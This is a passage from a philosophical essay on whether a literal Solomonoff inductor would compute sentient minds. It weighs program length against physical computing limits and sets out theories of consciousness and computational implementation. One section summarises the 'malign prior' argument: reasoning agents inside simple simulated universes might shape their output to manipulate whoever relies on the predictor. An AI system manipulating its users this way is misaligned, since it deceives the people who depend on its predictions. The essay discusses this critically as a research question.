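A literal inductor runs every program in the sense that, for any program and any number of steps, it eventually carries out that many steps of the program's computation, either in the program itself or in a version of it that produces no output. It never finishes the whole list, but the argument only needs each program that contains minds to be run eventually. A machine that someone eventually switches off gets through only the early part of its schedule, so whether it creates anyone depends on how early the first minds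 appear.

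## Which programs contain minds, and how soon would they be reached?

Some programs on a literal inductor's list almost certainly compute minds. Whether a machine with limited time would reach those minds depends on how long the programs are and how many steps they run before a mind appears.

### Worlds, single minds and transcripts

A program can compute a mind by simulating a world in which minds develop. The code would contain some laws of physics and a starting state. It wouldn't need to specify brains, because the inhabitants would develop as the program ran.

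A program can also specify a single mind directly. In Yudkowsky's example, one program on the list simulates the mathematician Terence Tao in a room. Yudkowsky supposes that this program is a petabyte long, or 8 × 10^15 bits, which is also the dialogue's rough estimate for the data in an adult brain's hundred trillion synapses. The inductor's total loss can therefore exceed Tao's by at most a petabyte, even though nobody knows how Tao's mind works. Even the 75-megabyte program for a baby's wiring would be hundreds of millions of bits long.

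Other programs print what a mind would print without computing a mind. The simplest kind stores a diary as text and prints it. Another kind comes from Yudkowsky's example of a library that contains every possible book. A very short program can print the whole library just by counting through all the strings of letters in order. Its output includes every diary anyone could write and a transcript of every conversation Tao will ever have.

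M depends only on what programs print, so it doesn't distinguish a simulated diarist from a stored diary if both print the same words. Intelligent-looking output is therefore poor evidence that a program contains a mind. Physics gives better evidence that some programs do, since a computer can apparently simulate processes governed by the known laws of physics as accurately as we like, including those in a brain. I know of no established physical theory that implies brains depend on physics no program can compute, though someone could still argue that they do.

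### Why a world can be shorter than its inhabitants

The dialogue puts the laws of physics at a few kilobytes, hundreds of billions of times shorter than the program for Tao. A whole universe can have a shorter description than one of the people in it, just as the program for the whole library can be shorter than the program for one book. A few lines of code print every book, but a program that prints only one has to contain that book or specify which one it is.

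Yudkowsky makes the same point with the digits of pi. If they behave like random digits, the text of *Hamlet* appears somewhere in them, but the number needed to specify where it starts is about as long as *Hamlet*. A given string of a million digits typically first appears after about 10^1,000,000 digits, and writing that position down takes about a million digits.

The shortest programs that contain minds are probably programs that simulate whole universes. Such a program computes every inhabitant, so it doesn't need to specify where any of them is. To print what one inhabitant says, such as Tao, it would also need that inhabitant's location, which may take a long description.

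Randomness makes little difference here, since a program doesn't need to specify the outcomes of chance events if it computes every possible history, as Schmidhuber's dovetailing program does. That program is short and is also on the inductor's list. So if any program computes a mind, the shortest one that does is no longer than the dovetailing program. But the dovetailing program may take an enormous number of steps to reach its first mind, so a program's length alone doesn't determine how soon an inductor would create anyone.

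### What the data favour

Data from an inhabited world may shift M's weight towards programs that contain minds. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers how a program might predict what a certain person will type next. It could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe from the beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. All four methods compute the person. Xu thinks that a program simulating our whole universe may well be shorter than one simulating the Earth, because the universe started in a simpler state than the Earth is in now.

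A program can also predict typing by counting which letters tend to follow which. Such a program is short, but it loses more bits on each keystroke than one that simulates the typist accurately. Suppose the simulation is 100,000 bits longer but loses one bit less per keystroke. It catches up after 100,000 keystrokes and has more weight from then on. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm adds that our observations include dealings with other people, so a program that explained those observations perfectly would need at least as much intelligence as anyone we meet.

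The simulation doesn't have to get every detail of the universe right. Yudkowsky considers a telescope that shows a distant galaxy as a hazy patch. Many arrangements of stars would produce the same patch, and M adds up the weights of all the programs that print it.

The main doubt about this argument is how many bits the address takes. Xu concedes that picking out one person's typing from a simulated universe is probably very complicated. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which proposes a different theory of how an agent should reason about the world it is part of, calls the rule that links a world to an observer's data a "bridge rule". It estimates that this rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics.

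Addresses also have odd effects on the weights. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* interprets the prior as weighting each moment of experience by the combined length of its universe's description and its address there. Moments near a conspicuous landmark get more weight because their addresses are shorter. The post quotes a friend's remark that creating the hottest object in the known universe must have been "a great benefit to our souls". The author accepts the weighting of universes but finds the weighting of moments "very wacky".

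Still, a long address adds only a fixed length to a program, and enough detailed data would make up for it. So it seems plausible that programs with people in them would come to dominate the forecasts after years of video from a busy street, but not in Yudkowsky's number puzzle, where the rule "add the last two numbers" is far shorter than any program that simulates a world.

Even where the data favour inhabited worlds, they don't make the first mind appear any sooner, because the weighted schedule allots time to programs by length, whatever the data are. The data only affect which programs an inductor keeps. If it drops every program that makes a mistake, a larger share of the remaining programs will contain people.

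### Simple universes with reasoning agents

Christiano and Xu have argued that some very short programs contain reasoning agents. In their view, agents in a simple universe might work out that their behaviour affects M, and might arrange their world's output to manipulate anyone who uses M to make decisions. The moral argument depends only on the claim that these agents exist.

Xu estimates the length of such a program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which each cell is alive or dead and its next state depends on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages. Xu takes the shortest, which a friend estimates contains about 4 bytes of real information, then allows 8 bytes for an eight-by-eight starting pattern and 2 bytes for a rule that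 reads off the output. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

The weakest part of this estimate is the starting pattern. Xu's evidence is that a pattern of ten live cells can grow forever, and that a pattern of twelve can copy itself in a related game. Growing and copying are much simpler than reasoning, and Xu admits to not being an expert. An eight-by-eight square has 2^64 possible patterns, and Xu doesn't identify one that leads to intelligent life.

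The 6-byte figure also depends on a language that suits the task. Xu chooses such a language because agents who wanted influence could concentrate on predictors whose universal machine made their own world short to describe. Someone asking what an ordinary machine would run can't choose the language this way. A machine could even have Tao built in as a one-bit program, but its builder would have had to put the petabyte into the machine.

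Most published objections concern the agents' influence. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that agents inside a program can't compute M, so they can't work out exactly what someone using it would conclude. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that substitute would give more weight to fast programs, and a program that has to simulate a whole universe first is slow. Xu also discusses the possibilities that the agents can't control the part of their world that the program prints, and that simulating other universes would take more resources than the influence was worth. Even if all these objections are right, the agents would still exist, though they would influence no one outside their program and might not know they were in one.

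Yudkowsky makes bolder guesses about program length. A simple universe could run for Graham's number of steps, a number far too large to write out in digits but easy to define, and produce a civilisation vastly more capable than Tao. Yudkowsky expects that some Turing machine with fewer than 1,000 states could extract good predictions from such a civilisation. The full instruction table for a machine of that size takes about 24,000 bits. Yudkowsky adds that even better predictors might exist among programs of up to 100 bits.

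These guesses treat running time as free, as M does. A machine that has to carry out the steps can't.

### The cost of reaching a mind

Under the weighted schedule, a program of l bits gets about one step in every 2^l. If its first mind appears after t of its own steps, the inductor reaches that mind after about 2^l × t steps in total. The exact figure may be a few times larger, as if the program were a bit or two longer.

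An extra bit of length thus delays a program as much as doubling its running time, which is why worlds are reached so long before directly specified minds. The program for Tao might be quick to run, but reaching it would take more than 2^(8 × 10^15) steps. A 1,000-bit world could take 2^(10^15) steps to produce its first inhabitant, and that inhabitant would still appear before Tao.

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational Capacity of the Universe*, calculated a physical limit on how many steps a machine could carry out using all the matter in the observable universe. In quantum mechanics, the maximum number of elementary operations a system can perform per second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd estimated the energy from the average density of matter, about 10^−27 kilograms per cubic metre, and the volume from which light could have reached us. Multiplying the resulting rate by the age of the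 universe, about 10^10 years, gives roughly 10^120 operations since the big bang, or about 2^399. Lloyd rounded freely, and keeping every numerical factor gives 10^123, which would allow programs only ten bits longer.

No one has measured when the first mind would appear, but suppose for illustration that it takes 10^40 steps, or about 2^133. That is enough to update a Game of Life grid of 10^20 cells 10^20 times.

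A 200-bit program would then take about 2^333 steps to reach, which is well within the limit. A 300-bit program would take about 2^433 steps, or about 20 billion times the limit, and a 1,000-bit program would take about 2^1,133. The longest program within reach has about 265 bits, or 33 bytes, which is the length of the text "The cat sat on the mat and purred".

The table shows how this maximum depends on the number of steps before the first mind.

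| Steps before the first mind | Longest program within reach |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 332 bits |
| 10^40 | 265 bits |
| 10^60 | 199 bits |
| 10^80 | 132 bits |
| 10^100 | 66 bits |

Xu's range runs from well inside these limits to far outside them. A 16-byte universe would be within reach if it produced a mind in fewer than about 10^81 steps, but a 1,000-byte universe would be out of reach even if it produced one on its first step. Yudkowsky's universe that runs for Graham's number of steps is out of reach no matter how short its program is.

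A full simulation of a universe like ours is also out of reach. Lloyd's figure is a lower limit on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the observable universe up to now, so a single run would leave nothing in the budget for the search. Stopping early helps little. The figure grows with the square of the universe's age, so a run to a tenth of the present age would still take 10^118 operations, which leaves room for a program of about six bits. Yudkowsky notes that physicists suspect an ordinary computer would take exponentially longer to simulate quantum systems. If so, it would do much worse. Simulating only one planet would take far fewer operations, but the program would need many more bits to describe the planet.

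The equal schedule takes even longer. It gives a program its 10^40th step only at stage 10^40, when it is also running programs 10^40 bits long. Getting even the 200-bit program that far would therefore take about 2^(10^40) steps in total. With Lloyd's budget, the equal schedule would get to about stage 390, so no program would have run for more than about 390 steps, and it is hard to believe that anything could have an experience in so few.

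Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that contains a mind, or how many steps it would take to produce one. If creatures much simpler than humans are sentient, such programs might be shorter or faster than the human case suggests. But 33 bytes is very little space to specify a world that produces even a simple animal.

### Brute force in a physical universe

These numbers largely support evand, the commenter who told Altair that even a computer made from the whole solar system would not get far enough. A computer with the mass of the Sun, working at Lloyd's limit for ten billion years, would manage about 10^99 operations, which is not quite enough to reach the 200-bit program in the example. A computer that ran on sunlight would have far less energy and fall much further short.

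Altair corrected evand about busy beaver numbers. The busy beaver number for n is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine that eventually stops can take before stopping. These numbers grow faster than any computable function, so a very small machine can run for an extraordinarily long time before it stops. A short program therefore isn't necessarily trivial, and no physical computer could run every short program to its end. A dovetailing process doesn't have to, since a mind might appear long before the program stops. The limit on the process is 2^l × t.

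gjm reaches a conclusion like evand's about prediction. An inductor restricted to programs below some maximum length would still be useless if it used the entire observable universe as a computer, unless the maximum was so small that it could do nothing useful anyway. Another commenter, NunoSempere, disagreed and offered the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences* as an abridged inductor that people do find useful. It is a fair example of useful prediction from short rules, but looking up a number sequence gives no reason to expect a mind.

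Mitchell Porter made a separate point about limited resources in reply to *Dreams of AIXI*, in which Cannell claims that we probably live in a simulation run by something like AIXI. Porter wrote that merely listing all programs of length n takes memory that grows exponentially with n, and running them takes more. A universe like ours "isn't even big enough to simulate all possible stars". So a brute-force search in such a universe would never find a program for a whole universe with physics like ours, and anyone living inside the search would be in a "sketchy, partial, approximate virtual reality".

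Lloyd estimates that the universe's memory is about 10^90 bits, without counting gravity. This would limit a process that resumes its programs, but not one that restarts them, because that process can generate programs one at a time and reuse the same memory. The point about time applies to both designs. But Porter's conclusion doesn't rule out minds in worlds that are small or have little detail, and the calculation of the computation required suggests that such worlds could still be reached.

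Porter also noted that the argument fails if the computer is in a universe with different physics. With unlimited time and memory, a dovetailing process would reach every mind on the list under either schedule. In our universe, the equal schedule would almost certainly reach none. The weighted schedule would reach one only if some very short program produces a mind quickly enough. If each program is allowed 10^40 steps, there are up to 10^80 candidates, and no one has shown whether any of them contains a mind.

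## Does computing a mind create a sentient being?

Someone can accept that an inductor would run programs that compute minds and still deny that those minds would feel anything. They might think that no computation is enough for consciousness, or that some computations are enough but a computer working through the inductor's schedule might not really carry them out.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

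In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) describe computational functionalism as the view that the right computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. The argument about the inductor needs only the sufficiency. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers calls the corresponding claim about minds "computational sufficiency", and he has a well-known argument for it.

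Suppose engineers make a chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as a particular neuron does. A surgeon replaces the neuron with the chip. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway, so the patient goes on talking and acting as before. The surgeon repeats this until the whole brain is silicon. If silicon can't support consciousness, the patient's experience must have disappeared along the way. It would be strange for it to vanish when one particular neuron was replaced. But if it faded gradually, a patient halfway through would have dim experiences while sincerely insisting that everything looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would be as conscious as the original.

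Replacing neurons with chips covers only part of the difference between a brain and the inductor. After the operation, the patient has billions of physical chips, each sending signals directly to others. A computer that simulates a brain usually stores some numbers for each neuron instead, and a processor updates them in turn. Someone could agree that silicon can support experience as well as flesh can and still think that replacing the network of chips with a list of numbers would end the patient's experience. Much of the disagreement about simulated minds is about this second replacement.

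In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2013) gives a different reason to take simulations seriously. If two things would both respond to every situation exactly as you would, there seems to be no way to test which one is you and which is only a model of you. Aaronson doesn't treat this as proof that the model is conscious, and thinks it is an open scientific question whether anyone could copy or predict a brain that exactly.

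### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to really understand anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replied that a simulated calculator really does add, since simulating a computation is a way of carrying it out.

Both examples are correct. Wetness requires water, while addition requires only the right steps from inputs to outputs. But the examples don't help us decide whether pain is more like wetness or addition. Another commenter agreed about the calculator and felt that consciousness resembles thinking, which seems computational, but hadn't seen a really compelling version of that argument.

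In a reply to Cannell under *Dreams of AIXI*, Porter treated consciousness like wetness, which simulating water does not produce. Porter held that experience happens only at the "base level of reality", so a physical brain in a vat could experience a simulation inside another simulation, but a brain that existed only in the program would experience nothing. Porter offered this as a postulate to counter Cannell's and acknowledged that it was a minority opinion on the site.

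The postulate needs some support, because a running computer is also a physical process at the base level. Porter's view requires the "right sort of physical process", so there has to be a reason why the process in a computer is the wrong sort. Integrated information theory and biological naturalism each give such a reason.

### Theories on which the hardware matters

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of physical causal structure. Its measure, Φ, is roughly how much a system's parts influence one another as a whole while doing different jobs. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that some very simple systems may be slightly conscious, but heaps of sand, groups of people and feed-forward networks (in which signals never loop back) are not.

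*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies the theory to computers and concludes that a computer as a whole would probably not form a single causal entity. It would break down into many small parts without any meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. A computer running the inductor would then be no more conscious than the same computer running a spreadsheet. But a silicon brain whose parts had nearly the same causal structure as ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Under the theory, a brain built from Chalmers's chips could therefore be conscious even if the list of numbers is not.

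Critics of integrated information theory object that it separates consciousness from anything a system does. As *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains, a feed-forward system can be functionally equivalent to a conscious one and have zero Φ. If the theory is right, no behavioural test could tell us which of the two was conscious. Defenders accept this because they think consciousness depends on a system's causal structure. I find it hard to see how anyone could confirm what either this theory or functionalism implies about a simulated brain.

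Biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on life. The neuroscientist Seth argues for a version of it in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. As Butlin and Lappas explain the position, brains constantly predict the state of the body and the world to keep the organism alive, and this activity is continuous with the metabolism by which living cells maintain themselves. A program that copied the predictions would leave out the living system they serve. Another approach, which Butlin and Lappas attribute to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, emphasises large-scale electrical patterns in the brain that depend on its chemistry.

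Proponents of these views can argue against consciousness in present-day AI by citing the many details of brains that it lacks. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to an interview with Seth, mentions that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. That is a serious obstacle for an engineer, but a literal inductor would eventually run programs that simulate every molecule in a body, including its metabolism and electrical fields. To deny that these programs are conscious, a biological naturalist has to claim, as Searle does about storms, that a simulation of metabolism is not metabolism.

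Emphasizing life doesn't require rejecting computational functionalism. Butlin and Lappas report that the neuroscientist Mark Solms accepts it but thinks a conscious system must maintain itself and balance several needs that can't be traded for one another on a single scale. A simulated animal that was both hungry and thirsty could presumably meet these conditions. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, also suggests that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

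### Where the debate stands

Butlin and Lappas describe computational functionalism as a mainstream view in philosophy of mind, though "certainly not the consensus". They think high confidence about whether AI systems can be conscious is hard to justify, because people disagree about the concept of consciousness, its relation to computation and which theory fits the data. Biological naturalism has become more prominent. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, reported that Seth had won the 2025 Berggruen essay prize for arguing that consciousness is inseparable from life. In his article, Seth considers artificial consciousness unlikely if AI continues along current lines, but more plausible as AI becomes more like brains or living things.

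The inductor argument is about beings who can feel good or bad, so consciousness alone would not be quite enough. Butlin and Lappas suggest that a conscious state might feel good or bad because it evaluates something. If so, many conscious agents would be sentient, since agents evaluate their actions and circumstances. The distinction hardly matters for detailed simulations of people, because if a simulated person is conscious at all, it would be odd for them to lack only pain and pleasure.

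Some philosophers think a being could have moral standing without feelings. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from the political philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person as someone with two "moral powers". One is the ability to understand what justice requires and act on it, and the other is the ability to form and pursue one's own idea of a good life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither requires sentience. If they are right, simulated people might matter even if Searle and Porter are right about feelings. A computer that simulates weighing reasons and forming plans seems to actually do those things, just as one that simulates addition actually adds, whereas simulating a storm makes nothing wet.

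This would cover only some of the inductor's inhabitants. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that a person must exercise these powers over time, so a being that existed for only a few minutes might be sentient without being a person. Most simulated animals presumably wouldn't qualify either. Rawls's conception is also about what members of a society owe one another, so it isn't obvious what it implies for people inside a program, who don't share a society with us.

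### Can a rock run the program?

Even if functionalism is true, we need to know when a physical process implements, or actually carries out, a computation. If the standard is too loose, almost everything counts as implementing one.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the argument in detail. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity keep disturbing it. If we call its states during the seven minutes s1 to s7, we can define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A,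 B, A, just as the automaton does. The same method works for longer sequences, including the one a simulated brain would go through.

Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the WordStar word processor. If these arguments work, functionalism implies that rocks have minds. The arguments would also remove much of the reason to worry about the inductor, because any suffering in its programs would already be occurring in every rock.

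Chalmers replies that the rock only happens to go through the right states. To implement an automaton in which A leads to B, a system must go to a state corresponding to B whenever it is in a state corresponding to A, however it got there. Slightly different weather would have put the rock in different states. If the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, the system must have a state corresponding to C that would lead to one corresponding to D, even if the system never enters it. Putnam's mapping covers only what happened between 12:00 and 12:07.

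Chalmers then shows that this condition isn't strict enough. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can meet the condition for every automaton that takes no input. The clock supplies an endless series of new states, and each dial setting supplies another series to match any of the automaton's states that didn't come up in the first. The usual next step is to consider only automata that respond to input, but that would exclude the programs that matter here, because a program that simulates a sealed world needs no input once it starts.

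Chalmers's main solution requires the parts of a computation to correspond to parts of the machine. In the Game of Life, a ten-by-ten grid has 2^100 possible overall states but only 100 cells. To implement it, a computer needs a separate physical region for each cell, and a change to one region must affect its neighbours' next states as the rules require. A rock with a clock and a dial has nothing like this structure. The condition rules out the rock even when the computation takes no input, so it also works for simulated worlds that receive nothing from outside.

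A fake implementation could still meet this condition by having every part record the previous state of every other part. Chalmers calculates that a fake with three parts would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps. He reasonably sets such fakes aside as physically impossible, but a literal inductor with unlimited time and memory is physically impossible too. A universe with room for the inductor might also have room for the fakes, and Chalmers admits that the definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

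More recent work also ties implementation to causal structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that a system implements a computation if a causal model of the computation is a suitable simplification of a translated causal model of the system. Which computations a system implements then depends heavily on which translations we allow. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) requires, among other things, a physically organised way of reading states and writing new ones, and states that survive small disturbances. A thrown rock fails this test because the symbols are only in the observer's description. An ordinary computer running the inductor would do well by any of these standards, because engineers build computers so that the next state depends reliably on the present one.

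Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) objects that the problem Chalmers addressed remains for any single run of a program, because any open system can go through the same sequence of states over a limited period. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) illustrates this with a digital counter. If we know a robot's inputs in advance, we can match each number the counter reaches to a state of the robot's control program. If going through those states is enough for experience, the counter has the experience too. Chalmers would answer that the counter wouldn't have responded properly to other inputs. But the robot didn't receive other inputs, and it is fair to ask why an experience happening now should depend on them.

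### Olympia and her idle machinery

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) examines this question with an imaginary machine. Suppose a program produces a toothache when it runs on a certain starting tape. A clockwork computer called Klara runs it, using a row of water troughs as the tape. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0.

Because the program and the tape are fixed, Maudlin can work out in advance which trough Klara will visit at each step and whether she will fill it, empty it or leave it alone. He arranges the troughs in the order of her visits and uses pipes to link those that stand for the same place on the tape. A second machine, Olympia, needs only an arm that moves from left to right, filling and emptying troughs according to their arrangement. The arm would do the same thing whatever the troughs contained. Nobody would say Olympia was computing anything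 interesting, so a functionalist should deny that it has a toothache.

Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and connects each float by a chain to a copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy's gears still. If a trough contained something unexpected, its float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over. With this machinery attached, Olympia would respond correctly to any tape, so the machine does run the program. But on the original tape no float moves, so everything happens just as it did with the arm alone.

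So the functionalist seems forced to accept that the idle machinery determines whether Olympia has a toothache. The problem gets worse if we put a thin piece of metal between the motionless gears of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but the copies would now jam if anything released them, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Whether she has a toothache would then depend on pieces of metal that have no effect on anything that happens.

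Chalmers acknowledges in a note that Maudlin's argument needs a detailed treatment. In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing something with the computation itself. *RE*, a mailing-list reply about the argument, lists more drastic options, such as denying that experience depends on physical activity or accepting that a recording can be conscious.

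Maudlin draws a more limited conclusion than Porter or Seth would. He holds that running the right program isn't sufficient for experience, but that a silicon brain or one made from water pipes might still be conscious. The parts that the program's rules depend on must be at work, not standing by. This seems to me the best fallback for a functionalist. The moral argument still applies to the inductor, because an ordinary computer resembles Klara much more than Olympia. Its processor reads the memory at every step, and what it does next depends on what it reads.

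### The inductor's odd features

A literal inductor computes minds in strange ways, and a functionalist may wonder whether this still creates sentient beings. The table assumes that the original computation would produce a mind if an ordinary computer ran it on its own. "Possible" means that Maudlin's argument gives no reason to rule out sentience.

| How the inductor treats the mind | Chalmers's account | Maudlin's requirement of active causes | Integrated information theory | Biological naturalism |
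|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enormous gaps between steps | Sentient | Possible | Probably not | Not sentient |
| Interleaved with other programs | Sentient | Possible | Probably not | Not sentient |
| Output that nobody reads | Sentient | Possible | Probably not | Not sentient |
| Computed again from the start | Sentient again | Possible | Probably not | Not sentient |
| Recording or stored table | Not sentient | Not sentient | Not sentient | Not sentient |

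Under the last two theories, the answer hardly varies from case to case, because it depends on the hardware, which here is an ordinary computer. The interesting cases are those on which functionalists disagree.

On Schmidhuber's resuming schedule, the two-hundredth program gets one step in every 2^200. On a computer that performed 10^18 steps a second, it would wait about 5 × 10^34 years between steps. Maudlin considers a similar machine that takes one step every thousand years and has its parts scattered for the other 999. He finds it "exceedingly odd" that this could be conscious but sees no way to turn that into an objection. Chalmers's conditions include no requirement about speed, and the paused state in memory still causes the next one when the program's turn comes.

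*Causal Event Networks* (2014) proposes instead that consciousness needs a minimum density of computation in space and time, and that a cognitive process cannot be split into separate stretches of time. If so, a slow inductor would create no sentient beings. But this is a postulate, and the minimum would be a new constant of nature that no one has measured. The answer would also depend on the computer's speed. A machine that spread Lloyd's 10^120 operations over the age of the universe would give the two-hundredth program about 10^42 steps a second, which is presumably dense enough for consciousness.

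Someone might also worry that experience takes time. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) quotes the psychologist William James, who thought the present moment has some breadth, like a "saddle-back" from which we look a little way into both the past and the future. A single step of a program is surely too brief for that. But our experience of a melody depends on the brain keeping some trace of the notes just gone, and a simulated brain would keep the same traces in its paused state. That state contains no record of how long the pause lasted. So James's observation seems to show that an experience needs many steps, but not that they have to come close together.

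**Interleaving.** Chalmers expects a computer running two sufficiently complex AI programs to have two minds, and suggests that a mind belongs to a physical system paired with one computation it implements. The inductor would have a very large number of such pairs. Maudlin's treatment of Searle's "Chinese room" supports this. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand, without understanding a word. Maudlin asks us to suppose that the program produces a toothache instead. We wouldn't expect the man's own tooth to hurt. If anyone had the toothache, it would be someone else, whose mind depended on the cards the man was moving.

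Reducing Suffering makes a related point with the "China brain", in which the citizens of China act out the workings of a brain by telephone. The citizens might all be tired and miserable while the brain they produced was relaxed, or the other way round. Tononi and Koch would deny that the group had a mind.

Sharing hardware does create a technical problem. Chalmers requires each part of a computation to have its own physical region, but an inductor running many programs might keep moving their data around its memory, as ordinary computers do. Chalmers suggests treating such a machine as implementing a more complicated computation, which in turn implements the original one. Shagrir raises a deeper objection in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. He thinks computational sufficiency is undermined by cases in which one system implements several minds at once. That may be a real difficulty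 when the computations overlap in the same physical states, but the inductor's programs have separate data and take turns, so it is closer to a laptop running two programs.

Many of the inductor's programs never print anything, and nobody would examine most of the others. Someone who thought computation existed only relative to an observer might say that an unread program computes nothing. On the causal accounts, it computes whether or not anyone looks. Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* presents a harder version, due to Andy Drucker, that uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Suppose we simulate your brain this way and hide the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer seems to be turning one random string into another.

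*Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* starts with a case where the key is near the computer, and the encryption seems to be only an extra layer between the program and the hardware. Moving the key away changes nothing in the computer, so it would be surprising if that ended anyone's experience. A functionalist who doubts that the encrypted mind is conscious should therefore object to the encryption itself, perhaps because it scatters each part of the simulated brain across the encrypted data and so breaks Chalmers's rule that separate parts of a computation must occupy separate physical regions. This objection doesn't apply to the inductor's ordinary programs, which are unencrypted even if nobody reads them.

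The FAST schedule restarts its programs in every phase, so a simulated person would live through the same events repeatedly. Chalmers's conditions don't depend on earlier runs, so if the first run contains an experience, a functionalist should say that the second does too. Aaronson asks about a computer that runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to guard against errors. Each run satisfies the conditions, but whether the reruns add value depends on how we count copies.

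Aaronson adds a stranger case, in which the computer runs the simulation and then runs it backwards to clear its memory. The backward run goes through the same states, but each step follows the reverse of the original rule. This makes it a different computation, and Chalmers's account doesn't settle whether it involves the same feelings, or any. Aaronson explores the possibility that a conscious system may have to keep amplifying tiny physical fluctuations into permanent, large-scale records, in a way that no digital description fully captures. If so, a digital inductor would never create a conscious being. He finds no prior argument for this condition convincing, but recommends it because it would resolve many paradoxes.

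Replaying a log of a finished run is different from computing the run again. In a replay, each state appears because it comes next in the log, so altering one state would not change the next. A replay therefore fails Chalmers's test and looks much like Olympia's arm. Chalmers compares it to a videotape of his life, which would go through the same sequence without being a cognitive system.

A table of answers is harder to dismiss, since it has responses even to inputs it never receives. Aaronson notes in *PHYS771 Lecture 10.5* that we could in principle simulate a person with a huge table of their responses to every question anyone could ask in, say, a million years. The table would be absurdly large, because each answer can depend on all the questions so far. Even with only two possible questions at each point, the hundredth answer alone would need 2^100 entries. Chalmers finds it troubling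 that, if automata had no internal parts, such a table might count as implementing the same automaton as the person. Requiring parts to correspond to parts solves this, because the table has only a next entry where the brain has billions of neurons that affect one another.

Something had to compute the table's entries, unless they appeared by luck or by a law of nature. Using the table might therefore be harmless even if making it was not. This matters for the halting oracle, which could be an infinite stored table. If that table had always existed, a machine could consult it to produce Solomonoff's predictions without computing any minds.

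Proof search would eventually write out a step-by-step record of every finite computation. On Chalmers's account, a search that simply lists all possible texts and checks each one probably doesn't implement the minds it records. The listing resembles a recording, because the machine writes each line without using the one before. The checker does perform each step of a mind, since it has to work out whether each line follows from the previous one. But it takes each new pair of lines from the page, so one step doesn't produce the next. If someone altered a line, the checker would reject the proof rather than go on to a different next state. A search that derived each new line from earlier ones probably would implement the mind.

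### Partial confidence in functionalism

Few people can be certain about these questions. Suppose someone gives functionalism a 50 per cent probability and thinks that, if it is true, there is a 60 per cent chance that an inductor's computer implements the minds in its programs. Their probability that these programs create conscious beings through computation is then 30 per cent. If the inductor computes a billion people, the expected number of conscious ones is 300 million.

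The average is a little misleading, because either nearly all of the billion people are conscious or nearly none are. If functionalism is false, running more programs doesn't improve the chances that one of them contains a conscious person. This differs from an ordinary risk, such as a drug that harms three patients in ten, and some people may want to treat it differently.

The probabilities also depend on the design. Replacing reruns with recordings would reduce the risk on almost every view, and so would consulting a table that already exists. Replacing an ordinary computer with one that had a physical part for each simulated neuron, wired together like a brain, would increase the risk. Many functionalists would see no difference, but the new machine might be conscious under integrated information theory. Slowing the machine down would help only if consciousness needs a minimum density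 of computation. A functionalist would say that it only made the suffering last longer by our clocks.

Butlin and Lappas argue that our practical choices have to take this uncertainty into account while it lasts, and that we shouldn't ignore a possibility that leading theories treat as realistic. They are concerned with AI systems that someone might build soon, but their reasoning also applies to the inductor. Someone who gives functionalism only a 5 per cent chance can't dismiss the moral argument on that ground alone, because the number of possible victims is so large. That person would need to be nearly certain that computation is not enough for sentience, and none of the arguments against functionalism seems strong enough to justify that.

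## How many minds, and do copies and weights matter?

People who worry about the literal inductor often say it has infinitely many victims. They could mean that it computes infinitely many different minds, that infinitely many of its programs compute the same mind, or that it runs the same program infinitely many times.

### Different minds, padded programs and reruns

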